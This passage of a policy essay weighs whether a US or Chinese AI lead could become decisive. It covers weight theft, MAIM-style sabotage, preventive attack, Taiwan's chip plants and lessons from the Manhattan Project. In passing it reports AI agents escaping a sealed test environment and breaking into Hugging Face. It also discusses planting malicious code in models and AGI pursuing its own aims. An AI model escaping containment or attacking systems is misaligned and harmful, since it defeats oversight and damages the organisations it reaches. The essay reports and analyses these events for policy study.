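Hendrycks and colleagues write that a country which began a recursion first might keep its advantage "for years—or indefinitely", but they give no evidence for this. The current lead is small. Estimates that Anthropic cites put the best American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. These estimates cover only models that outsiders can test, and laboratories in either country may have better ones that they have not released.

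The same number of months could matter much more during a recursion. Suppose the leader starts one four months before its rival, and research then goes ten times faster. By the time the rival starts, the leader will have made as much progress as the whole field would have made in 40 months at the old pace. If both then continue at the same speed, the rival stays four months behind, which is now a large gap in capability. It would catch up only if the leader started running out of easy improvements, made a serious mistake, or had its work stolen.

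Theft could close the gap suddenly. A model's weights are computer files, so a spy who copied them would get in one operation what had taken months and billions of dollars to produce. Distillation is slower, gives an imperfect copy and requires access to the stronger model's answers. A laboratory could prevent distillation by keeping its best model for its own researchers, but that would not stop a spy inside the company.

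A stolen model would not make the two countries equal, however. The thief would need chips to run it, and with a tenth of the leader's computing power, it could run only about a tenth as many automated researchers. If the leader were making ten months of ordinary progress every month, a model stolen in March would also be far out of date by May. To keep up, the thief would have to steal repeatedly or learn enough from the first theft to continue alone.

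Theft therefore limits a lead strongly under ordinary conditions but less during a recursion. Better security would help the leader, but Hendrycks doubts that companies could keep out a superpower for many years. A government planning to dominate its rivals could not safely assume that they would never obtain its most important model.

### A four-month lead in practice

A lead in AI becomes a military lead only when armed forces have something they can use. The following example, with invented figures, compares a four-month lead with the time it might take to produce a usable weapon. The leading country starts designing the weapon on the day it gets the necessary AI, and its rival gets equally good AI four months later.

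| Stage | Hardware, slow case | Hardware, fast case | Software only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | 30 months | 5 months | 1 month |
| Production and deployment | 36 months | 9 months | None |
| Training and new plans | 12 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| Total | 78 months | 18 months | 2 months |
| When the rival gets equally good AI | 74 months before the weapon is ready | 14 months before the weapon is ready | 2 months after the weapon is ready |

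In the slow case, the rival has more than six years to design countermeasures with AI as good as the AI that designed the weapon. In the fast case, the leader finishes over four times sooner, but the rival still has more than a year. The leader might have much better AI by then if its AI were recursively improving itself, but the rival could spend the time building decoys and dispersing its launchers, neither of which takes much AI. The rival could also see the leader deploying satellites, drones and interceptors.

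To have the hardware ready within four months, the leader would have to complete the slow case's 78 months of work about 20 times faster. Fearon doubts that factories and armed forces could move nearly that fast, because a new weapon requires thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests. Automated factories might remove some of those delays, but the leader would first have to build them. Pimpale does not expect his shield to be possible before the mid-2030s, and it would require a large lead that lasted for years.

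New software, by contrast, such as a cyberweapon or a better way to analyse existing satellite images, could be ready before the rival had comparable AI. Winter-Levy points out that the rival might not know about an advance in image analysis, so it would have no reason to hide its launchers more carefully. A lead of a few months could therefore matter a great deal for espionage, cyberattacks and the early stages of a conventional war. But to disarm a nuclear power, the leader would still need physical weapons to destroy the rival's submarines and launchers, and it would have to trust software it had never been able to test on the real targets.

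## Would a rival attack first, and would it work?

A government that foresees a rival's superintelligence project could build countermeasures or try to destroy the project. An attack makes sense only if the government notices the danger in time, believes in it strongly enough to act, can stop the project for long enough to matter, and expects to survive the retaliation. Since 1945, governments have often considered such attacks on nuclear programmes and occasionally carried them out.

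### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. Some Americans wanted to fight before the Soviet arsenal grew. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace. Days later the air force suspended the head of its war college, who had said he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if ordered to. President Truman rejected preventive war in a broadcast that September, and Eisenhower's government rejected it again in 1954.

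American leaders had moral objections to attacking the Soviet Union, but an attack would also probably have failed. The United States had only about a dozen atomic bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army could have responded by overrunning much of western Europe. By the time the American arsenal was large enough to do much more damage, the Soviet Union had bombs too.

China was a weaker target. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. American officials also studied air strikes and covert sabotage, but a State Department study of April 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. President Johnson's advisers decided in September against an unprovoked attack, and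 China tested its first bomb on 16 October. The bomb used enriched uranium, not the plutonium American analysts had expected, so an attack on the plutonium plant might have missed the material for it.

In August 1969, after fighting on the Chinese border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. China had a small arsenal by then, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

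On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating. Iraq was already at war with Iran and could do little to retaliate. But it then started a secret programme to enrich uranium, and its nuclear workforce grew from about 400 to about 7,000 over the next decade. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme. Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, because Osirak was poorly suited to making one and the secret programme was better suited. Israel had a clearer success in September 2007, when it bombed a reactor that Syria had built with North Korean help. Syria did not rebuild it.

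Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them, and estimates of the delay range from a few months to about two years. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. International inspectors could not account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire ended the fighting after 12 days, but by March 2026 Iran and the United States were fighting again.

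Except in Syria, these attacks caused uncertain delays and gave the target a stronger motive to continue. A year's delay might still matter much more in an AI race, because a country six months behind could use that year to take the lead. Israel and the United States gained only time from delaying Iran.

None of the countries that suffered these attacks had nuclear weapons. Even a strong conventional threat can prevent an attack. In 1994, the Clinton administration considered bombing a North Korean reactor but feared that North Korea would respond by shelling Seoul. Delaney observes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct war. The record therefore gives little reason to expect missile strikes on American or Chinese data centres. It is less useful for predicting covert sabotage, which can remain secret and is easier for both governments to play down.

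### RAND's study of preventive attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers three scenarios in which AGI might lead a state to start a war. The paper, which RAND later published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

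Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables in their framework:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect;
- how well the different ways of preventing it would work;
- what each of those ways would cost;
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, or that the rival would make excessive demands once it was stronger.

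The pressure to attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they expect change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. It is weaker if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because a country that is behind can hope to catch up. Clark concludes that teaching leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more likely to start a war over it.

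The finding about monopoly complicates the case for MAIM, in which the country that is behind usually does the sabotage. A plausible explanation for the finding is that a country with AGI would know what the technology could do, might already have better weapons because of it, and would be attacking a weaker opponent, while a country without AGI would have to attack a stronger opponent based on a forecast of the technology's abilities.

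Some American analysts are already thinking about attacks by the country leading the race. Stokes of CNAS wants Washington to consider striking Chinese data centres even before China has AGI. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it reckless to bomb data centres over how China might use them in future. Proposals like Stokes's give Beijing reason to fear an American attack as well as American superintelligence.

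Burdette and Demelash are more optimistic than Delaney, whose first two estimates together imply a 42 per cent chance of an effective Chinese attack. But his figure assumes that America is trying to build superintelligence, and it includes cyberattacks, while theirs is about war. China could sabotage American laboratories for years without either country calling it a war.

Leaders may also not know what to expect from AGI. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of another RAND paper, points out that this uncertainty might make the pressure to attack especially strong, or might make leaders less willing to take great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. The State Department's study of China in 1964 is an example of the more cautious reaction.

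### Seeing the threat in time

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, tested MAIM against established theories of deterrence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions:

1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing a red line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor that line.
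3. It can explain clearly where the line is.
4. It is believably able to carry out the threat.
5. It is believably willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost exceeds what the other side would gain.
7. The other side takes costs and benefits into account.

Hendrycks and his co-authors set the threshold for an attack at an intelligence recursion. Abecassis thinks this is far too late, because a recursion might finish before anyone could identify it and respond. It would also be hard to say when one had begun. The share of Anthropic's research that AI leads rose steeply between February and August 2026, but no day in that period was an obvious time to attack.

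Setting the line earlier would also cause problems. Abecassis notes that a model that is better at writing software will probably also be better at AI research, so a ban on the dangerous ability would block much ordinary progress. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can add abilities after training. A foreign government would have to track all this from outside.

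Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. If it were faster, inspections could support an earlier line. They add that deterrence does not need exact lines, since people obey laws that rely on vague words like "reasonable".

The point about speed is fair, but it depends on a forecast. Their answer about inspections is weaker, because Abecassis had already identified the difficulty. A state is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but it needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Without inspections, it might have to threaten targets it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or sites unconnected with AI, and the other government would have good reason to resist what looked like blackmail.

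Jason Ross Arnold raised the related objection that rivals cannot easily observe AI development, so a sudden advance might catch them off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this but say it applies to any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that the danger comes from the race, but a government that has promised to sabotage a dangerous project must decide when to act using poor information, while one that has made no such promise can more easily wait. The objection therefore holds unless rivals would attack even without such a promise. MAIM's supporters believe they would, though the history of nuclear-armed rivals gives some reason to doubt it.

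### How much time sabotage would buy

Developers regularly save copies of a model during training and watch its performance closely, so if a saboteur corrupts the training, they can go back to an earlier copy. They lose the work done between the sabotage and its discovery. Delaney suggests that China might do more lasting harm by hiding malicious code in American models, or merely claiming that it had, because the US government might then be afraid to use them for military work.

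Destroying the machines would cause a longer delay, but the attacker would need to destroy a lot of them. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack destroyed the same share of the chips a company was using for a ten-month training run, and the rest continued at their normal speed, the run would take a little over 11 months. To add six months to a year-long run, the attacker would have to destroy a third of the chips, and the company could replace many of them by diverting chips from its paying customers.

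In tabletop exercises that Abecassis had seen, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed progress, but he had yet to see hacking, spying or even missile strikes stop it. The games cannot show how real data centres would fare, but they suggest that people who think carefully about sabotage expect it to become a continuing nuisance.

Wildeford and Delaney have similar doubts in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Companies can rebuild data centres or train a model across several sites, and a determined government could put its machines underground. A nuclear missile that reaches its target will almost certainly destroy it, but nobody knows how well an attack on an AI project would work.

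Hendrycks and Khoja answer that data centres, fragile hardware supplies and laboratories with lax security are all exposed now, and that protecting them would slow a country down. This is convincing for the next few years, but less so if companies learn to train their best models across many smaller sites.

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, raises a deeper objection. A government that defies a threat to its project may lose only the project, which it would also lose by giving in. Suppose, as an invented example, that a project costs $500 billion and success is worth $20 trillion. Racing then has a positive expected value as long as the chance of escaping sabotage is above 2.5 per cent. A cautious government might be deterred even if its chance were somewhat better than that, and one that feared losing control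 of its own system would value success less. But a threat to destroy the project is a weak deterrent if leaders see a huge prize. Making it stronger would mean threatening something else they value, which brings the standoff closer to ordinary war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to race, because that government would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. These benefits would make the race slower and perhaps safer, but they do not answer the objection to the stronger claim that sabotage would deter the race altogether.

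### What the victim might do in return

Under nuclear deterrence, a leader knows what an attack looks like, who launched it, and that the victim can destroy the attacker afterwards. Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM lacks a similarly clear trigger, a reliable way to see the danger and an easy way to identify the attacker. They also say that governments do not yet share an understanding of the rules.

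Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. This answers some of these objections, but it does not show that the saboteur would be safe from retaliation. Washington has warned that it might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on a data centre in Texas would be even more dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney suspect that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

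A country that can attack secretly is less likely to face retaliation, but its victim could retaliate against the wrong country. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways for a country to protect its AI projects from attack. It can make an attack likely to fail, threaten to punish the attacker, or offer its rival reasons to leave the projects alone. Threatening punishment works poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. For example, Russia has a strong motive to sabotage American AI, and in a crisis Washington might blame China for a Russian attack.

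Delaney lists actions that would be harder to keep small, including frequent assassinations of leading researchers and a nuclear explosion high above the United States that would damage electronics across the continent. He considers the more violent actions much less likely. They are also the most likely to cause a long delay, so a nuclear-armed government may be unable to cause enough delay without risking a war it could not survive. This is the strongest objection to MAIM, and Hendrycks and Khoja have only a partial answer. They hope that milder attacks would convince the leading country that worse ones would follow, and that it would negotiate to prevent them. That country might equally decide that its rival was bluffing, or strike back.

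Wildeford and Delaney also doubted that either government would recognise superintelligence as a mortal threat, since the United States and China were only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn those months into an overwhelming lead. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a reader defending MAIM added that stealing the leader's model would also count as a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap. A rival would probably find theft the most attractive form of interference, since it would gain a model without destroying anything.

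### The danger of a hair trigger

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr worried most about stability. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats their warning that two governments watching each other's laboratories for the critical moment could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hundreds may be too many, because only a few sites can currently train the largest models, but the figure would become more accurate as companies spread their work across more sites.

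The critics at RAND had also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance deserves that description, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They say that escalation is unavoidable if rational states race without cooperating, and that agreed limits and inspections would make it less dangerous. The moral argument has some force, but it does little for stability, because Washington would probably see an attack on an American company as aggression, however sincerely Beijing believed it was defending itself. RAND's objection is stronger against the version of MAIM that its proponents think exists by default than against one that already has inspections and clear limits.

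Their critics propose almost the opposite policy. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. India and Pakistan made a similar promise about their nuclear facilities in 1988 and still exchange lists of those facilities every year. He would support the promise with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and data centres that could survive an attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend making AI infrastructure more resilient and preparing to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. Burdette and Demelash favour dispersing and hardening data centres so that a preventive attack would be less likely to succeed.

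*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, advises governments against hardening their AI projects, so it and Mazarr disagree about whether vulnerability keeps the peace. The answer depends on how fast AI develops. If superintelligence comes gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, resilient data centres would remove a temptation to attack without giving anyone a sudden advantage. If it comes suddenly, over a few months, the same protection would stop rivals from preventing the leader from finishing. Mazarr accepts that he could be wrong if a single clear threshold appeared. MAIM's supporters have to accept the risk that years of mutual threats might cause a war over a danger that never arrived.

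MIRI suggests a third approach, which keeps the threat of force but draws the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Satellites and trade records can reveal more about chip factories than about what a model is learning. A serious drawback is that governments would have to give up many useful forms of AI long before anyone knew that they were dangerous.

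### Whether AI helps the saboteur

Covert sabotage depends mostly on hacking, and AI systems are rapidly getting better at it. A saboteur needs only one way in, while a company has to protect its staff, software, cooling equipment and power supply. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can get into the systems of a real AI company. But defenders can use the same tools to find weaknesses and then fix them, as Firefox's developers did with Anthropic's model that spring.

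Assessments published in 2026 do not clearly favour either side. Rendall and colleagues write that AI could improve cybersecurity but is also a potent means of undermining it. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) advises the American military to use AI to make its own networks more resilient.

For MAIM, it matters more which country has the better AI. The target is usually the leader, which can use its best model to search its own systems for flaws before anyone else has a model as good. If a recursion widened the gap, the rival's hackers would face stronger defences just when they most needed to get through. The rival might then attack earlier, or plant malicious code years in advance and hope that nobody found it. Better AI hacking could therefore shorten the time deterrence works, even if it helped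 attackers more than defenders on average.

A country with weaker AI could still bribe an employee, cut a power line or tamper with equipment before delivery. These methods take longer to organise and are more likely to expose the people who carry them out, but software updates cannot prevent them all.

### Attacks on data centres

The clearest recorded attack came in March 2026, when Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. This weakens Wildeford and Delaney's objection that governments regard missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable, because at least one government has now treated data centres as ordinary targets in a war.

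Iran's attack on the data centres is poor evidence that a rival would bomb an AGI project in peacetime. Iran was already fighting, and it attacked commercial sites outside American territory, in two countries without nuclear weapons. There was also no sign that it was trying to stop the development of a particular AI system. The attack does show that an American company's data centres abroad are easier to reach, and less dangerous to attack, than those at home. The deals to build large AI data centres in the Gulf may therefore give America's enemies more targets.

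Covert sabotage would leave less of a record. A company might mistake it for a technical fault, or discover it and keep quiet to avoid alarming investors. There is no publicly confirmed case of one superpower sabotaging the other's AI training, which could be due to restraint, secrecy or lack of interest.

### Taiwan's chip plants

The United States and China could also go to war over Taiwan without either attacking a data centre. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force, a position that long predates talk of an AGI race. But the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, and most of its best plants are on the island.

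Many people in Taiwan have seen its chip industry as protection, because a war would cut off chips that China's own economy needs. American export controls weaken that protection. If China cannot buy the best chips anyway, it has less to lose from a war that stops their production, and American companies have more to lose. A blockade of Taiwan would let China slow American AI without attacking American soil. Hendrycks and Khoja believe powerful states could interrupt the supply of AI hardware for months or years.

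Capturing the plants would be much less useful to China than closing them, because they depend on foreign machines, spare parts, materials and engineers and would probably stop soon after an invasion. Closing them would seriously set back an American project that was still years from finishing. If American companies were doubling their stock of chips every year, a year without new ones would leave them with half as many as they had planned. But closing the plants would do little to stop a project that was only a few months from finishing, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working.

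A war that began over Taiwan for traditional reasons could also spread to AI projects. Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once the United States and China were fighting. New American chip plants would reduce the damage, but they might give Washington less reason to defend Taiwan.

Deterrence over Taiwan has a clearer red line than MAIM does. Washington is deliberately vague about whether it would fight, but as MIRI notes, the implicit red line is a large-scale attack, which would be hard to miss. Under MAIM, governments would be unsure both what the response would be and what would trigger it. China could still test the line around Taiwan gradually, for example by inspecting a few cargo ships and then many. If those ships carried AI chips, each government would have to judge whether the other was enforcing a territorial claim or trying to win the AI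 race.

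## What carries over from the nuclear age and what does not

All sides in the dispute draw on the nuclear age. Supporters of a crash programme cite the Manhattan Project, supporters of MAIM cite deterrence, and many supporters of restraint cite arms control. These precedents are useful only if events happened as people remember them and if AI resembles nuclear weapons in the relevant ways.

### The wartime project

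Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany could be building them. The US Army took charge of American work on the bomb in the summer of 1942 and tested one in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed around 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. In its most expensive year it took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP. Most of the money paid for enormous plants in Tennessee and Washington state that made enriched uranium and plutonium. Only about 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs.

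By 1942 physicists knew that a bomb was possible in principle and roughly which problems they had to solve. Human brains show that general intelligence is possible too, but nobody can calculate how much computing power a superintelligence would need, or be sure that present methods lead to one. A government that copied the Manhattan Project now would be spending on a less certain goal. This uncertainty is a reason not to start a crash programme, but it has become a weaker one since companies found that larger training runs produced more capable models.

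### A rival that had already stopped

The German threat was much smaller than the scientists feared. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942 because his armaments chief and physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The US Army began its own programme that same summer.

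In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that German atomic bomb research had not got far. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos that winter for reasons of conscience. Common Dreams quotes his later judgement that one state had usurped atomic science "to give it political dominance". Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered, when the United States could still use it against Japan. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an essay in War on the Rocks, that Einstein later called signing the letter his biggest regret.

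Critics of an AGI race can cite this history to question the Commission's confidence about China. Defenders of the wartime project can answer that nobody in Washington knew what Hitler had decided, and that a Nazi monopoly would have been a catastrophe. Both points are fair, and together they support finding out what a rival is doing, and deciding in advance what evidence would justify stopping, which nobody did in 1942.

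The Manhattan Project's serious competitor turned out to be the Soviet Union, a wartime ally. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, and at least two other people there gave Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium bomb. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was nearly a copy of it. Historians often estimate that the spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

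### Ownership, purpose and success

The American army built the nuclear industry, and the government owned the plants, the uranium and the bombs. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) observes that the main actors, intellectual property and investment in AI are private, and thinks it is too late for governments to monopolise the technology. A state AGI programme would therefore have to absorb an existing industry.

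This weakens the case for a crash programme, but it does not help people who want AI companies to slow down. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) reports a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

Gibbons compares a company head's power to release a model with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas company heads answer mainly to investors. Impeachment would help little during a half-hour missile attack, and Gibbons accepts that people can reasonably question how well such checks work. Still, the comparison is a good argument against letting companies decide alone what to release. It does not support a state-run AGI project, which would give the government both powers.

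Civilian uses of atomic energy came after the bomb. The first nuclear power station to supply an electricity grid opened in 1954, nine years after Hiroshima. AI companies, by contrast, sell products to the public from the start, and armed forces adapt those products. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology, but accept that an arms race could develop in military AI.

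That difference supports the view that there is no single race to win. It also complicates MAIM and a treaty, because the same data centre may train a dangerous model and run a hospital's software. A government that bombed or closed the data centre would stop both.

The 1945 test showed within seconds that the bomb worked. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, nuclear weapons also have a binary strategic value, because a state either has one or does not, and even a crude one has huge political effects. But the value of AI rises by degrees. If no single AI achievement matters as much as getting the bomb, the United States has less to gain by being first, unless progress ends in a sudden intelligence explosion.

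### Secrets, uranium and chips

Los Alamos was a fenced army site where officials censored the mail, and Soviet intelligence still obtained the bomb's design. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from this that even with Los Alamos-level security, an AI project's key ideas would leak, rivals would stay close behind, and the leader would have very little time for safety research at the end. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants American laboratories to gain a lead and then use some of it to work on safety.

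The Soviet Union needed uranium as well as the design to make a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had tried to buy up the world's supply, and he believed that the Soviet Union had very little good ore. But Soviet teams seized about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany in 1945, and Soviet-controlled mines in eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia soon produced much more.

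Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium, because governments that controlled uranium could restrict who built bombs. Hatz describes two limits to this comparison. Chips are not radioactive, so inspectors would find them harder to detect. Nuclear history also has no equivalent to the release of a model's weights, which anyone with enough chips can use immediately. The Soviet Union, by contrast, needed years to build the factories for a bomb whose design it already had.

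In other respects chips are easier to control than uranium. Many countries have uranium, but only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Quantity also matters more with chips than with plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and once the Soviet Union could make that much, it could build a bomb however much the United States had. An AI developer with half as many chips can run roughly half as many experiments, so partial controls can slow a rival for as long as they last. This is probably the most useful support nuclear history gives to people who want to preserve an American lead.

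### A product that can act

Gibbons borrows the Defense Department's term "surety" for the measures that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. She doubts that anyone could apply the same standard to AI, because companies make money by spreading their models widely. A warhead also does nothing until somebody fires it, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed test environment and then attacked Hugging Face, an incident Gibbons also cites.

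The nuclear analogy is weakest on the question of control, and this difference favours the critics of racing. Unlike the country that built the first atomic bomb, a country that builds AGI may be unable to rule out that its invention will pursue aims of its own.

State ownership would not necessarily make AI safer. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* points out that government control did not prevent nuclear accidents. A lump of plutonium at Los Alamos, later called the "demon core", killed two physicists in separate accidents in 1945 and 1946.

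A government may also be less cautious than the company it deals with. Gibbons notes that Anthropic lost a Defense Department contract over its concerns about using its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which she says the courts found unlawful.

### Compton's three in a million

Nuclear scientists came closest to the fear of losing control when they worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues use this episode to show how careful people were when they were not racing. In their account, Compton set Oppenheimer a risk limit of three in a million after the defeat of Nazi Germany, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that limit.

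The date is wrong and the number is doubtful. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* cites a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, said Oppenheimer had considered the possibility by 1942. In his memoir, Compton also dates his conversation with Oppenheimer to that summer and recalls wanting a firm conclusion that a bomb could not ignite the air or the sea.

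The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in The American Weekly, as Nautilus explains, so it is a second-hand report published 17 years after the conversation. The scientists calculated that the heated air would lose energy much faster than nuclear reactions could supply it. Bethe called ignition "incredibly impossible" and did not describe them as weighing small odds.

The scientists' caution dates from 1942, when they thought that Hitler might be ahead of them. Compton wrote in his memoir that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. If his account is roughly accurate, people can insist on strict safety even in the middle of a race. That lesson is more encouraging than the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which wrongly places the caution after the German threat had gone.

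But the Manhattan Project physicists' caution barely held them back, because their calculations were reassuring. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for a superintelligence. A government that adopted Compton's supposed limit on acceptable risk would have to stop development until somebody could.

Even good physicists sometimes get such calculations wrong. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* describes the American hydrogen bomb test of 1 March 1954, which scientists expected to release the energy of four to six million tons of TNT. It released about 14 million, and the fallout poisoned several hundred people. The designers had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

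### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, which is the closest historical parallel to the lead Aschenbrenner wants. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with at talks in London in September 1945, but the talks ended without agreement. Over the next three years, Stalin tightened his control of eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin.

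The American monopoly on the bomb did bring some benefits. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million within two years of victory and still felt able to promise western Europe protection. The bomb may also have made Stalin more careful. During the Berlin blockade, President Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber used on Hiroshima, to bases in Britain, and Soviet forces did not shoot down the planes supplying the city. But Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war so soon after the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War.

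The American lead also ended sooner than the United States expected. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month.

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* grants that the bomb gave the United States unparalleled influence, but argues that the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than ever. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy estimated the chance of nuclear war as between one in three and even.

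People who expect superintelligence to give a decisive advantage can reply that the United States had very few bombs during its nuclear monopoly, while an intelligence explosion might give the leader thousands of new weapons in a short time. If they are right about the speed, the monopoly is weak evidence of how much power the leader would have, but it is still useful evidence of what a government does with such power. The United States could not use its monopoly to make other countries obey, and Truman refused to start a preventive war.

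### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 an American committee published a plan to prevent any nation from controlling the bomb. Under the plan, an international authority would control the world's uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. Oppenheimer wrote much of the plan, which is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report after the two officials who led the effort.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added a rule that no great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the agreement. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. In July, while the two sides were still talking, the US Navy set off two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The Soviet Union abstained when a UN commission voted on the plan in December. It could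 have vetoed the plan in the Security Council, so the plan was never adopted.

Hatz summarises several explanations for the Baruch Plan's failure: worsening US-Soviet relations, fears for national sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. The Soviet government also saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Better terms might not have been enough, because Stalin had ordered his own crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. Under Baruch's terms, he would have had to open his country to inspectors and give up that programme while the Americans still had bombs.

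Aschenbrenner's proposed settlement has a similar weakness. He wants the leader to offer its rival safety and a share of the benefits if the rival stops trying to catch up. The United States made Stalin much the same offer, and he chose to build a bomb. Supporters of racing could reply that the Soviet Union was only three years behind at the time, and that a rival with no hope of catching up might have accepted. That is possible, but there is no example of it in nuclear history.

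The plan's failure is also a reason to be less hopeful that an AI disaster would bring governments together. A September 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, which Minval Politika republished in Russian, argues that AI has not yet had an event like the atomic bombings to turn fear into political action. But even Hiroshima did not lead to an agreement on international control. Hatz cites research by Zaidi and Dafoe, who found that between 1944 and 1951 politicians seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive or extreme. Governments adopted none of the plans for an international monopoly.

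International control came much later and in a weaker form. The UN's nuclear inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency, was founded in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. One of the studies Hatz reviews argues that the superpowers could agree on the treaty only when each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

### The 23 years before the ABM Treaty

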